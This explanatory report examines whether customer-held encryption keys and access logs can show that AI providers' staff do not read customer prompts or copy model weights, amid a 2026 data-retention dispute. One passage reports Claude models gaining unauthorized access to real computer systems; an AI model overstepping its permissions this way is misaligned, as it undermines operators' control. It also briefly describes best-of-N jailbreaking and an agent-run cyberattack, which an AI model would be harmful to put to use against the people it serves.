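# Whether customer-held keys and access logs can prove limits on an AI developer's staff access to weights and data

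## Who can read the data and the weights, and what proof would have to show

When a business uses a large language model over the internet, its prompts and the model's outputs pass through machines that a provider runs. The provider is usually the company that developed the model and sometimes a cloud company. Some of its employees can read what customers send. Some can also copy the model's weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

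Providers say that staff cannot read customer data, or can do so only under strict control, and that few employees could copy the weights. To support these claims, they offer encryption keys that the customer holds, logs of who opened what, and in some cases hardware that signs a statement of which software it has loaded. A key can limit access and a log can record it, but it is a separate question whether either gives an outsider good reason to think that no unrecorded access took place. That question became a commercial issue in 2026.

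### The retention dispute of 2026

Until June 2026, eligible business customers of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could use those models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing a request. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners, and withdrew the arrangement for both. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required all prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days, whether customers reached the models through Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Customers with zero data retention had to switch retention on or do without the new models. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), the research firm Forrester's advice to its clients, interpreted the rule as overriding agreements they had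 already negotiated and leaving them no opt-out.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. A filter that judges each request alone and then discards it cannot detect this pattern. Anthropic had already considered the idea, reporting in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that by 2 April it had finished an internal study of how new retention policies could improve its safeguards.

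Anthropic gave several assurances along with the rule. It said that, by default, none of its personnel could read the retained conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers could see them, and only through a controlled access path, for example after an automated system had flagged them. Each access would be recorded in a "tamper-proof log" that reviewers could not suppress or modify. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it. Eligible organisations could add customer-managed encryption keys, held in their own key service, and a log that let them see staff access.

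Many customers were nevertheless unhappy. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models and that Microsoft had restricted their use internally. Anthropic had predicted in its August risk report that the policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. The passage appears in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

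In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026, OpenAI committed to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models and said that its staff could not review customer content. It was testing Private Safety Processing, a set of automated checks across related requests that pass OpenAI only a limited signal. A footnote made an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI must report by law. OpenAI keeps these images and staff review them by hand, even for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI also promised a technical white paper for September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that, until the paper appeared, nobody outside the company could check whether the system traced patterns across requests without any employee reading them. The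 paper does not seem to have been made public by the end of November.

Anthropic revised its terms on 1 September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that would keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until that system was ready.

The 30-day rule was still the default at the start of December 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies it to six models, the latest being Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were added on 9 November. The word "drops" in Willing's headline therefore overstates the change. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta on 23 November. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* explains that enterprise customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and responses but may now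 keep them in their own cloud. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the beta on Anthropic's own platform covers requests through the main programming interface but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. The interim zero-retention option remains available for eligible customers' internal applications, though Anthropic may modify or withdraw it. For customers on Amazon's cloud, its last day is 31 December 2026, according to an Amazon announcement reproduced in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*.

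In September, OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to a small group of companies. On 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a closed test of Private Inference, which is meant to hide prompts from OpenAI even while the model processes them.

Nearly all of this argument was about storage: whether a copy exists after the request, for how long, and in whose account. Employees can also read a prompt in several other places, so a customer who wins on storage has limited only some of their access.

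### The path of a prompt

Suppose a lawyer at a bank pastes a draft contract into an application that runs on a hosted model, and the application encrypts the text before it leaves the bank. This encryption in transit keeps anyone who taps the cable between the bank and the provider from reading the contract. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists typical terms, with TLS 1.2 or higher (the protocol that also secures web pages) for data in transit and the AES-256 cipher for data in storage. But the provider's gateway also holds the key to the encrypted traffic and decrypts the contract on arrival, so whoever controls the gateway can read it.

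From there the text goes to an inference server, the machine that runs the model. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and loads a number for each into the processor's memory. A lookup table can turn these numbers back into text. The data can't stay under ordinary encryption here because the model computes on unencrypted values. An engineer with full rights on the server could in principle copy its memory, or change the serving software so that it writes each prompt to a file.

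Protection at this stage is called encryption in use. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. OpenAI's Private Inference is one example. A Russian report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), describes isolated hardware with checkable limits on access and compares it to the way Apple handles cloud requests to Siri. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese report of 26 November, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the names of the testers or a launch date. If a provider offers encryption only "in transit and at rest", the contract is unencrypted in memory while the model works on it, whether or not the customer has zero data retention.

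The server may also keep some of its work. If the lawyer asks a second question about the same contract, the service can reuse cached intermediate results instead of processing the whole document again, and it charges less for doing so. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes these cache reads as the model reading inputs it has already processed and stored. The cached values are numbers the model has computed from the text, and someone who has both the values and the model can in principle recover the words. It is therefore fair to ask how long a cache lasts and who can reach it, even under zero data retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives certain features only a qualified "yes" for zero retention, because the company keeps some limited data to run them.

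Safety classifiers, which run next or in parallel, are smaller programs that check prompts and outputs for signs of misuse. Anthropic applies them to all traffic, including that of customers on the interim zero-retention option. Providers do not count this as staff access, which is reasonable so long as the classifier passes on no more than a category and a severity. If an alert quoted the offending passage, whoever handles alerts would see part of the contract. The bank therefore needs to know exactly what the alert contains and who can change that.

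The 2026 dispute is about the retained copy. Encryption at rest makes this copy unreadable to someone who steals the disk, because the storage system writes only scrambled data to it. It does little against an employee who has permission to read the file, since the system decrypts the file for anyone with that permission. Where the copy is kept depends on how the bank buys the service. Under the June terms, it stays with Amazon for Amazon Bedrock customers, with Google for customers of Google's platform, and with Anthropic for its direct customers. Even where the customer supplies the storage, the provider has the text first. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, mentions temporary copies that Anthropic keeps until the transfer and then promptly deletes. According to Exame, the stored record may include the model's reasoning as well as the lawyer's prompt and the response.

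Data can remain in backups after its deletion date. Storage systems routinely make extra copies in case a disk or a data centre fails, and deleting the main copy on day 30 does not remove a backup made on day 29. The provider has to let the backups expire or destroy the key that decrypts them. Anthropic states the 30-day limit on its public page without mentioning backups, and refers readers to a white paper for technical detail.

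If a classifier flags the contract, a person may review it. The contract is plain text again on the reviewer's screen, and the reviewer could photograph it without leaving a trace in any system. The reviewer may also work for a company other than the model's developer. According to HKU SPACE's copy of the announcement for Amazon's version of Fable 5.1, Amazon keeps prompts and outputs in its own systems for human safety review and does not have to share them with Anthropic. A bank that reads only Anthropic's promises about its own staff would overlook Amazon's reviewers.

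Where zero data retention works as described, it eliminates the stored copy and its backups, and therefore nearly all human review. The data could still be read at the gateway, in the server's memory, in the cache or at the classifier.

### The path of a weights file

Models are trained on a cluster, a large group of linked processors that each hold part of the model's weights in memory. The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. These copies remain after training, and the late ones are nearly as good as the final model. Researchers load these files to test the model, compare versions and train it further. Encryption at rest protects the files on disk, but a researcher who is allowed to start a job that loads the model can trigger decryption without holding the key.

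To serve customers, the provider copies the finished weights file to inference servers. Each group of servers that answers requests needs the whole model in memory, so the number of copies grows with demand. Some copies sit in other companies' data centres. According to Anthropic's *Features overview*, Amazon runs Claude on Bedrock and Google runs it on Google Cloud, while Anthropic runs it on Microsoft's Azure and on a separate Amazon-hosted platform. In all four cases, the weights are on machines that a cloud company owns.

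Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5, the public product, has extra protections in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. If those protections are separate programs that check traffic, a thief who copies the weights from a Fable 5 server gets the model without them.

Weights differ from prompts in two ways that matter for proof. First, weights are much larger. A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes (the figures are illustrative, since developers rarely publish real ones). Copying it over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes, and an attentive network team could notice. Someone could copy a contract from a customer's prompt in a fraction of a second, or simply read it on a screen. Second, a customer can hold the key to its own data, but nobody outside the developer normally holds a key to the developer's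 model, so the developer itself would have to refuse access to the staff under suspicion.

Outsiders also have less public information about weights. In a risk report from early 2026 that is more than a hundred pages long, Anthropic gave model weight security roughly two pages, alongside an appendix that it redacted. There is a decent reason for brevity, because a detailed account of the defences would help a thief.

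### Who counts as staff

At least six kinds of insider could make the claim "Our staff cannot read your data" false, though it sounds like a claim about one group of people.

- Reviewers open flagged content as their job. Anthropic speaks of a small set of them and gives no number.
- Engineers with production access can log in to the live machines to repair faults. They may come across customer text in memory, in error reports or in the traces that debugging tools leave.
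- Administrators can change permissions, the serving software or the logging system. Such a person may have no right to read anything today and can grant that right tomorrow, use it, and take it away again.
- Contractors and service providers work for other firms. OpenAI says that it encrypts business data between itself and its service providers, so some of the data evidently goes to them.
- The cloud host's employees run the buildings and the machines, and sometimes the safety monitoring too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that on Bedrock and on Google-managed deployments the cloud company operates the new safeguards.
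- AI agents act on employees' instructions. An agent that an engineer sets to fix a fault typically works with the engineer's own permissions, and it can go through more text in an hour than the engineer could in a month.

Agents are the newest entry and the hardest to classify. Both companies say that their automated safety systems read customer content, and neither counts those systems as personnel. A general-purpose agent directed by an employee falls between personnel and automated safety systems, because the employee can ask it to summarize a prompt that no person has read. Agents also do things that nobody asked for. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. Those incidents didn't involve staff reading prompts, but they make it hard to assume that an agent will stay within its instructions when its permissions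 allow it to do more. The contents list of the risk report from early 2026 shows that Anthropic monitors its employees' use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and the code changes they propose, which suggests that the company takes this kind of insider seriously.

The wording of a promise determines which of these people it covers. OpenAI's August post refers to "OpenAI personnel". The terms Help Net Security describes for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are broader, because they exclude review by both Anthropic's personnel and the cloud provider's. A buyer should ask whether contractors and agents count as personnel.

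### Four grades of assurance

The weakest form of assurance is a promise, in a contract or a public statement. It has some value because a customer can sue if the developer breaks it, and a company that sells to banks has a lot to lose. But this deters the developer only if the customer has some chance of finding out that the promise was broken.

A technical restriction is better. Either most employees have no permission to open customer content, or the content stays encrypted under a key the provider does not hold. This stops curious or careless employees, who probably account for most improper access. It is less effective against people who can change the restriction.

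If a log records who made each access, when and why, someone can ask questions later, and employees who know this act with that in mind. The log does not block access, though, and it is useful only for the access it covers.

The strongest grade of evidence is the kind an outsider can check, because it would look different if the claim were false. A customer might withdraw a key and see whether the provider's systems lose access to the data. An auditor might have an employee open a test document at a known time and see whether the access appears in the log.

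The grades are easy to confuse because a customer who reads a description of a restriction or a log has only a promise that it exists. For example, Anthropic's June terms describe a controlled access path, which is a technical restriction, and a tamper-proof log, which is a record, but a bank that reads about them on a web page has seen neither. Only the optional customer-managed keys and visible access log give the bank something it can control or inspect itself. The public terms also state that *reviewers* cannot suppress or modify log entries, but they don't mention the administrators who run the logging system. Anthropic may well have a good answer to that which it hasn't included in the terms.

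OpenAI's August post has a similar gap. OpenAI argued that its personnel cannot access content on its own storage because they have no copy of the customer's keys. That follows for the stored file. But the automated safety system has to read the file to find misuse, so the plain text exists for a while in some machine's memory. OpenAI's conclusion therefore holds only if no employee can reach that memory or alter what the safety system sends out. The keys alone cannot ensure this, though hardware protection or strict control over software changes might.

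### Why "nobody looked" is harder to show than "somebody looked"

A genuine log entry proves that somebody read the data or weights, but logs cannot prove that nobody did, because that claim covers every possible way in, including those that aren't logged.

To show that nobody reached the data, a provider has to list every route by which someone could have done so. For each route, it then has to show either that the route stayed closed for the whole period, or that every use of it leaves a log entry nobody can remove and there are no entries. An empty log for the review tool doesn't prove that nobody read the data from the server's memory or the backups. If the list omits even one route, the argument fails, however good the evidence is for the others.

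A little arithmetic shows how much an empty log is worth. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks at the log, that an improper access took place, and let *c* be the chance that such an access would have left an entry. If the log is empty, the chance that an access took place anyway is

*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*).

Suppose *p*, the chance of access before anyone checks the log, is 10 per cent. If *c*, the share of accesses that leave an entry, is 90 per cent, an empty log lowers that chance to about 1.1 per cent. If *c* is 50 per cent, the chance falls only to 5.3 per cent. If the access would have gone by a route without a log, *c* is zero, the chance stays at 10 per cent, and the customer learns nothing. The provider usually knows *c* far better than the customer does. An employee who wants to stay hidden will pick the route where *c* is lowest, so protection against deliberate misuse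 depends on the coverage of that route rather than the average.

The customer cannot draw up the list of routes alone, because only the provider knows how its systems fit together. Willing sensibly suggests that buyers ask whether prompts, responses, logs, metadata and safety signals stay with the provider, where the monitoring data is stored, who controls the keys, which jurisdictions can reach the infrastructure, and whether any human can access customer content. Most of these questions have short answers, but an honest answer to the last one is the full list of routes, covering each of the six kinds of insider at each stage of the prompt's path.

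Such a list also goes out of date. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic changed where retained data could be stored, added four models to the rule and opened a beta that covers only some features. Each such change can open or close a route, so a list that was complete in September could be missing one by December, even if nobody lied.

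## Customer-managed encryption keys and what the key log records

The stored copy of a prompt is easier for a customer to control than any other place where staff might read it. By default, the provider encrypts this copy with its own keys and alone decides who can decrypt it. With a customer-managed key, the provider's systems must first send a decryption request to a key service in the customer's cloud account. The customer can withdraw permission at any time, and the cloud account can keep a record of the requests, called the key log here.

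OpenAI sells this arrangement as Enterprise Key Management (EKM), and Anthropic offers customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK) to eligible organisations. Both use envelope encryption, which determines most of what a key can prove about staff access.

### Envelope encryption

A key service, such as AWS KMS, Google Cloud KMS or Azure Key Vault, stores a key and uses it on request without releasing it. A provider could send every prompt to the service for encryption, but that would be slow and expensive. Envelope encryption uses two keys instead. A data key encrypts the content, and the customer-managed key encrypts only the data key. OpenAI describes the sequence in its overview of EKM:

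1. OpenAI's systems generate a data key.
2. They send it to the customer's key service, which encrypts ("wraps") it with the customer-managed key and returns the wrapped version.
3. They encrypt the customer's content with the data key and store the wrapped data key beside it.
4. To read the content later, they send the wrapped data key to the key service, which decrypts ("unwraps") it and returns the data key.
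5. They decrypt the content with the data key.

Let *K* be the customer-managed key, *d* the data key and *m* a message. The provider stores E*d*(*m*), the message encrypted with *d*, and E*K*(*d*), the data key encrypted with *K*. A thief who steals only these two items cannot read the message without *K*. The key service never receives *m*. The provider never receives *K*, but it does receive *d*, and anyone who has *d* and the stored file can read the message.

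OpenAI's August statement that its staff have no copy of the customer's keys is correct about *K*. But if the arrangement works like EKM, OpenAI's systems generate *d* and, as OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* confirms, keep it in memory for a time.

In some systems, the key service generates the data key. AWS gives the example of its storage service, which requests a data key from KMS and receives one plaintext copy and one encrypted copy. The system that encrypts the content ends up with the data key even when the key service generates it.

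### Setting up a key

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar procedures. The customer creates a key, allows one published identity belonging to the provider to encrypt and decrypt with it, and registers the key with the provider. On Amazon's cloud, OpenAI asks the customer to create a role that OpenAI's systems can take on only by presenting the customer's organisation ID. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* tells the customer to name Anthropic's role in the key's policy and require the organisation ID with each request. These IDs help prevent mix-ups between customers, but they don't distinguish one employee of the provider from another.

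A careless setup can give the provider too much access to the key. An earlier guide from June, Anthropic's *Configure AWS KMS for CMEK*, warned about a step in Amazon's key-creation form. If a customer entered Anthropic's account number there, the whole Anthropic account would get broader rights over the key, and Anthropic's validation test would still succeed. A successful test therefore shows that the provider can use the key, but not that only the intended role can.

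The main terms below come from OpenAI's overview and FAQ and from Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* as it stood at the end of November. Details marked "June" come from the Anthropic document's June edition, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Products | ChatGPT Enterprise and the API | Claude Platform, Claude Enterprise, and Claude on Google Cloud where Anthropic manages it |
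| Key services | Amazon, Google, Microsoft; Oracle for API projects only | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Customer attaches a key to | A ChatGPT workspace or an API project | A workspace on Claude Platform; the whole organisation on Claude Enterprise |
| Rotating the key | Old data stays readable | Needs no change at Anthropic (June) |
| Switching to another key | Cuts off the old data | Requires a new workspace and migration of the data (June) |
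| Revocation takes effect | Typically within one hour | Within about an hour |
| Features lost | Those still in alpha or beta | Depends on the product; managed agents lost their memory feature (June) |

When a customer rotates a key, the key service creates new key material for future encryption and keeps the old material so that older data stays readable. OpenAI states that rotation does not affect access to the data. To block access, the customer must revoke the provider's permission, or disable or delete the key.

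### What the customer gains

The customer can revoke the key without the provider's cooperation by changing a setting in its own cloud account. Once the data keys in the provider's memory expire, the provider's systems can no longer decrypt the data they have stored. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise users then lose their earlier conversations and custom GPTs. API customers can no longer download earlier batch files, use earlier fine-tuned models or refer back to earlier responses.

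The customer can test this by revoking the key and trying to open old conversations. They would still open if the provider's normal service had another way to decrypt the data. Revocation also helps with backups, which may otherwise outlast a deletion date. In Anthropic's June edition, backups and snapshots inherit the key, so disabling it makes them unreadable too, including forgotten ones.

However, the test covers only the normal service. It cannot rule out that someone has saved a copy of the data key or the decrypted text. OpenAI says it never writes data keys to storage, and there is no particular reason to doubt this, but it is a promise about OpenAI's own software. An engineer who changed that software to save the data key, and who also copied the encrypted files, could read them at any later date without another request to the key service.

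Revoking a key may also not stop software that is already running. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest*, which seems to date from around 2024, explains that revocation stops customers from downloading training data or deploying fine-tuned models, but that models already deployed keep answering requests until the customer deletes the deployments. OpenAI describes a stricter result for its own service. Customers should therefore ask what happens to anything the provider has already decrypted and loaded.

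The customer also gains a log that the provider doesn't control. An administrator at OpenAI or Anthropic who could alter the company's internal records has no permission to edit a log in the bank's Amazon account. The cloud company still runs that log, so the separation is weaker when it also hosts the model. On Claude Platform on AWS, for example, Anthropic accesses the customer's key with credentials that Amazon issues for the workspace, so the bank depends on Amazon for the key service, the log and the credentials.

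The customer also has to make sure the log is switched on. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* says the cloud provider's audit logs record every operation Anthropic performs with the key, but Google leaves the relevant logs off by default, according to Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with Google Cloud KMS*. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with Azure Key Vault* warns that key operations leave no audit trail unless the vault has a diagnostic setting. An empty log on either cloud may therefore mean only that nobody enabled logging.

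### A read at 10:20

Suppose the bank's key log is on and the bank's lawyer opens a stored conversation at 10:00. The provider's system sends the wrapped data key to the bank's key service, which returns the data key and adds one entry to the log. The system then keeps the data key in memory for up to an hour.

At 10:20, an employee of the provider opens a message encrypted with the same data key. The key is already in memory, so the provider's system does not contact the bank's key service, and the key log gains no entry. The employee could open hundreds more messages under that data key before 11:00, and the log would still contain only the entry from 10:00, just as it would if no employee had read anything.

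This is normal behaviour for a cache. AWS's *Data key caching details* describes the same order of steps in Amazon's encryption software, which first searches the cache for a matching data key and obtains a new one only if it finds none. OpenAI says caching reduces delay and cost and keeps the service running through a short outage of the customer's key service, which are sensible reasons to use it. It also tells customers to expect far fewer key requests than messages.

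Anthropic's page on staff access, *Access Transparency*, states that key-use logs "are not a per-read record". Anthropic's systems cache keys for short periods, so one human read does not necessarily produce its own decryption entry. Anthropic directs customers to its separate access log for a record of individual reads, and describes the key log as independent confirmation of patterns of key use. That description is fair, but it is a narrower claim than a buyer might infer from "every operation".

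The example assumes that the employee's review tool shares a cache with the service the lawyer uses. If the tool runs on separate machines with their own cache, the read at 10:20 could cause a second request and a second entry. Neither company documents how it divides its caches. But the bank would learn little even from a second entry, because the requests arrive under a service identity. Anthropic's requests carry the name *anthropic-cmek-client-us* on all three clouds, and OpenAI's requests on Amazon's cloud come through the one role that the customer created for it. The identity is the same whether a lawyer has reopened an old chat, a classifier is checking it, an engineer is repairing a fault or a reviewer is reading it. The entry can identify the key, the time and the calling service, but it doesn't include an employee's name or a reason for the request.

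On Amazon's cloud, Anthropic's requests also include a workspace identifier, so a customer can trace an entry to one workspace but not to a message. How much content one entry might represent depends on how often the provider changes data keys. OpenAI's FAQ gives two figures, every 24 hours in one answer and about every 60 minutes in another. If a project uses one data key at a time, 30 days of content would use about 30 keys at the slower rate and about 720 at the faster, and an employee who copied all of it would need to unwrap no more keys than that. A customer who saw 30 entries and didn't know the rate could not tell whether they represented about 30 hours of content or all 30 days.

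The cache also delays revocation. If the bank withdraws permission at 10:05, the data key from 10:00 can remain usable until 11:00, so an employee could still read the message at 10:50. Anthropic's June edition warned that requests already in progress might continue to succeed during this period. If a bank revokes a key because it suspects misuse, someone could keep reading for up to an hour without creating a new entry in the key log.

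In the earlier calculation about empty logs, *c* was the chance that an improper access leaves an entry. For the key log during busy hours, *c* is close to zero, because the data key is probably already in memory.

Caching keys for less time would produce more log entries, but the model would still work on unencrypted text, and someone can copy that text from a server's memory without making a request to the customer's key service. Standard customer-managed keys also lack two controls found in other systems. An external key manager, which runs outside the cloud that stores the data, can refuse individual requests, and some systems release keys only to software that the hardware has identified.

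### Data outside the key

A revoked key protects only the data encrypted under it. Anthropic's current documentation sets out coverage separately for each product, so customers have to look up the features they use. The June edition had a single list. It covered the content of messages, attachments sent with them and the configuration of tools, and it left out several kinds of data:

- Chats, files and sessions from before the customer attached the key. Anthropic leaves these under its own keys and does not re-encrypt them. The current edition keeps this rule, and the setup guides suggest starting with a new workspace.
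- Caches, and any data that the service keeps for less than 24 hours.
- The activity feed, audit logs and telemetry (measurements that software sends about its own operation). Anthropic's reason is that customers need their compliance records even after revoking a key.
- The Workbench, a tool in Anthropic's web console.
- Some beta and research-preview features.

The 24-hour rule matters most for staff access, because recent prompts are often the ones an insider would want. If the service keeps a working copy of a prompt for 23 hours, an employee who can reach that copy can read it without using the customer's key. Revoking the key does not affect the copy, and the key log does not record the read. Telemetry is harder to judge. It may contain only timings and error codes, but debugging records sometimes include fragments of customers' text, so a buyer should ask what Anthropic's contains.

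OpenAI's overview mentions only one exclusion, that customers with EKM cannot use features still in alpha or beta. But it doesn't list the data that stays under OpenAI's own keys, and a system of this size almost certainly has caches and telemetry too. It also doesn't specify which key encrypts the flagged images that OpenAI keeps for manual review even under zero data retention. OpenAI's shorter list of exclusions is therefore not proof that its coverage is wider than the other company's.

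Anthropic can also re-encrypt content outside the customer's key. It does this in the rare cases when it preserves particular content beyond the normal retention period, for instance when a safety review has confirmed severe harm and an investigation is continuing. A human reviewer or an automated safety system can start this process, and Anthropic reports it to the customer as an event in a separate feed. Everything else it retains stays under the customer's key.

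The exception is justified because a customer under investigation could otherwise destroy the evidence by disabling a key. But the key log alone would not show when it is used. Anthropic's systems must decrypt the message with its data key before encrypting it again. In the key log, this decryption looks like any other use of the key, or leaves no entry if the data key was already in memory. The second encryption uses a key outside the customer's key service, so the preserved copy remains readable after revocation. Any employee who could run the same steps without triggering the report could also take a copy out of the customer's control. Customers rely on Anthropic's internal controls to prevent that.

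### What it costs the customer

The most serious drawback is the risk of losing data. If the customer deletes its key, Anthropic cannot recover the data that the key protected, and OpenAI cannot restore a workspace by attaching a new key. A bank that holds its own key to guard against the provider's insiders could therefore lose years of conversations through a mistake in a routine clean-up of old cloud resources, or because an angry administrator at the bank deleted the key. Anthropic reduces this risk on Microsoft's cloud by requiring purge protection, which keeps a deleted key recoverable for a fixed period.

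The decision is also hard to reverse. Anthropic does not let customers remove or replace a key after attaching it, and OpenAI says its only plan for backing out is to start a new workspace. Envelope encryption does not require this, since Microsoft's service lets customers switch back to Microsoft's keys. A provider could argue that permanence makes the protection stronger, because nobody can quietly return the data to the provider's own keys. But the customer still has to commit before it has much experience with the system.

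Revocation is also awkward to test. OpenAI recommends that customers test it in a separate workspace, because a test on the live one would make its existing data permanently inaccessible. This is sound advice, but it means the customer runs its best test on unimportant data and must assume that the live workspace behaves the same way.

Anthropic's customers face a further trade-off, because a Claude Platform workspace must retain data to have a key. A customer with zero data retention therefore has to turn retention on for that workspace. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a workspace*, the usual 30-day storage then applies, and so does Anthropic's access for safety and security purposes. The customer gains control over a stored copy that would not otherwise exist. Zero retention is the better protection for a customer whose main concern is that staff might read its prompts,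 if it is available for the model the customer wants. The key is more useful to a customer that has to accept retention anyway, as the default terms for Anthropic's newest models require.

Customer-managed keys also have smaller drawbacks. Requests to the key service can add a little delay, and a long outage of that service eventually stops the provider from reading or writing stored data. Anthropic also turns on its access log for organisations that adopt a key, and organisations with that log cannot call the Claude API directly from a web browser.

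### What a key log can still expose

The key log is most useful when the customer knows there should be little or nothing in it. Suppose the bank uses one workspace only for ordinary message requests and stops sending traffic to it on 1 September. The data keys in memory expire within about an hour. Some key requests may still follow for legitimate reasons, such as automated safety checks on the retained messages. Under the default terms, Anthropic deletes those messages after 30 days. Any content it keeps longer is not protected by the bank's key, so reading it requires no request to the bank's key service.

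By mid-October, Anthropic should have nothing left to decrypt in that workspace, so a decryption request on 15 October would need an explanation. Anthropic might have deleted the data late or restored a backup, or somebody might have run a routine test of the key. An employee might also have read data that should no longer have existed. The bank could not tell from the log which of these had happened, but it would have a dated record that Anthropic's staff cannot edit, and it could ask the company about that specific request.

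Refused requests are also informative. If the provider's systems keep requesting a key long after the customer has revoked it, something is still trying to read the old data. On Amazon's cloud, each time a customer has Anthropic check its key, the log records four expected "access denied" errors, which Anthropic suggests customers can filter out. A filter that hides every refusal would probably hide suspicious ones too, so it should match only the pattern of the check.

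A burst of requests that doesn't match the customer's own activity can also be revealing. OpenAI tells customers to expect occasional spikes when data keys in memory expire or users return to old conversations. The bank can compare the spikes with its own records of who was using the application. If hundreds of requests arrive at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when none of the bank's staff or automated jobs was active, someone may be working through the archive. A request under an unfamiliar identity would be more serious, because a correctly written policy gives access only to the provider's published identity.

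These signs appear only if someone uses the key while the customer is inactive or requests data old enough to have left the cache. An employee who reads that morning's messages during working hours would probably cause none of them.

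## Keeping the stored data or the decision to decrypt with the customer

Even when a read of stored data leaves an entry in the bank's key log, the entry gives no reason for the read, and the bank had no chance to refuse it. An external key manager, by contrast, can receive a reason with each request and refuse the request. Another option is customer-owned storage, which keeps the files in the customer's account, so the provider has to return to that account whenever it wants to read one. Anthropic and OpenAI have each begun to offer some customers this kind of storage, combined with automated monitoring for misuse.

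### Key requests that come with a reason

Google's Cloud External Key Manager (Cloud EKM) lets cloud customers keep an encryption key with another company or on their own machines, so that Google never holds a copy. OpenAI's EKM is a different product, so a buyer who sees "EKM" in a contract should check which kind of key service it refers to.

Google's Key Access Justifications feature adds a stated reason to each request for an externally managed key, according to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency documentation*. When a Google system needs to open a stored file, it sends the wrapped data key and a code for the reason to the external key manager. The key manager checks the code against the customer's rules, then either unwraps the data key or refuses. A bank, for example, could approve all requests caused by its own users and refuse the rest.

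The main codes are easier to judge beside what a customer could check them against:

| Reason given | What it covers | What the customer can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-initiated access | One of the customer's users or programs opened the data | Its own application logs |
| Customer-initiated support | Google staff are working on a support case that the customer opened | Its own list of support cases |
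| Google-initiated service, or response to a production alert | Repairs, recovery from failures, urgent faults | Google's outage notices, if there are any |
| Google-initiated review | Checks for security, fraud, abuse or breach of terms | Usually nothing |
| Third-party data request | A court order or other legal demand | Nothing, unless Google is free to share the demand |
| Unspecified, or not expected | Google's system supplied no reason | Nothing, but the rules can refuse it |

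Google's own systems write the reason given for each decryption request. The key manager can confirm that a request came from Google, but not that the reason is true. The customer can sometimes catch a false reason. For example, if a request cites a support case on a day when the customer has no case open, the customer can raise the contradiction with Google. Repairs and abuse reviews happen inside Google, so for those the customer has to rely on what Google says.

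A dishonest employee would give the most believable reason for access, which is that the customer opened the file. A Google administrator could try this by resetting the password of the customer's top administrator and signing in as that person. Google has a separate code for customer activity soon after such a reset. This suggests that its designers considered insiders, but the bank still relies on Google's software to attach the code.

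Being able to refuse a request protects the bank more than being told the reason for it. If the bank refuses, the file stays encrypted whatever the employee's purpose was, unless a system still has the data key in memory and can decrypt the file without sending a request to the key manager. An engineer who cannot open the data may be unable to repair the service. Google Cloud also offers Access Approval, which lets a customer directly approve or deny access by Google employees.

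The reason codes don't show why another company used the key. Suppose the bank keeps the key for its Claude workspace in Google's key service. The bank has authorized Anthropic to use that key, so Google would presumably classify Anthropic's requests as customer-initiated access. Google cannot tell whether a lawyer at the bank or an engineer at Anthropic caused a particular request. Anthropic would have to supply that information, but its key requests, like OpenAI's, currently identify a service and give no reason. Separate codes for user traffic, automated safety checks, repairs and human review would make both companies' key logs considerably more useful.

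### Why the provider wants to read at all

A customer who refuses every request for safety review gets strong confidentiality, whether that customer is a bank or a criminal who opens an account and chooses the same settings. This is the main reason AI developers do not simply give customers a veto over these reviews.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. The Next Web describes a series of questions that each look like ordinary research but together suggest preparation for a cyberattack. Help Net Security cites a September threat report from Anthropic about an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Theft of a customer's credentials is also hard to detect from single requests because, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise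 Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, each of the thief's requests looks ordinary on its own.

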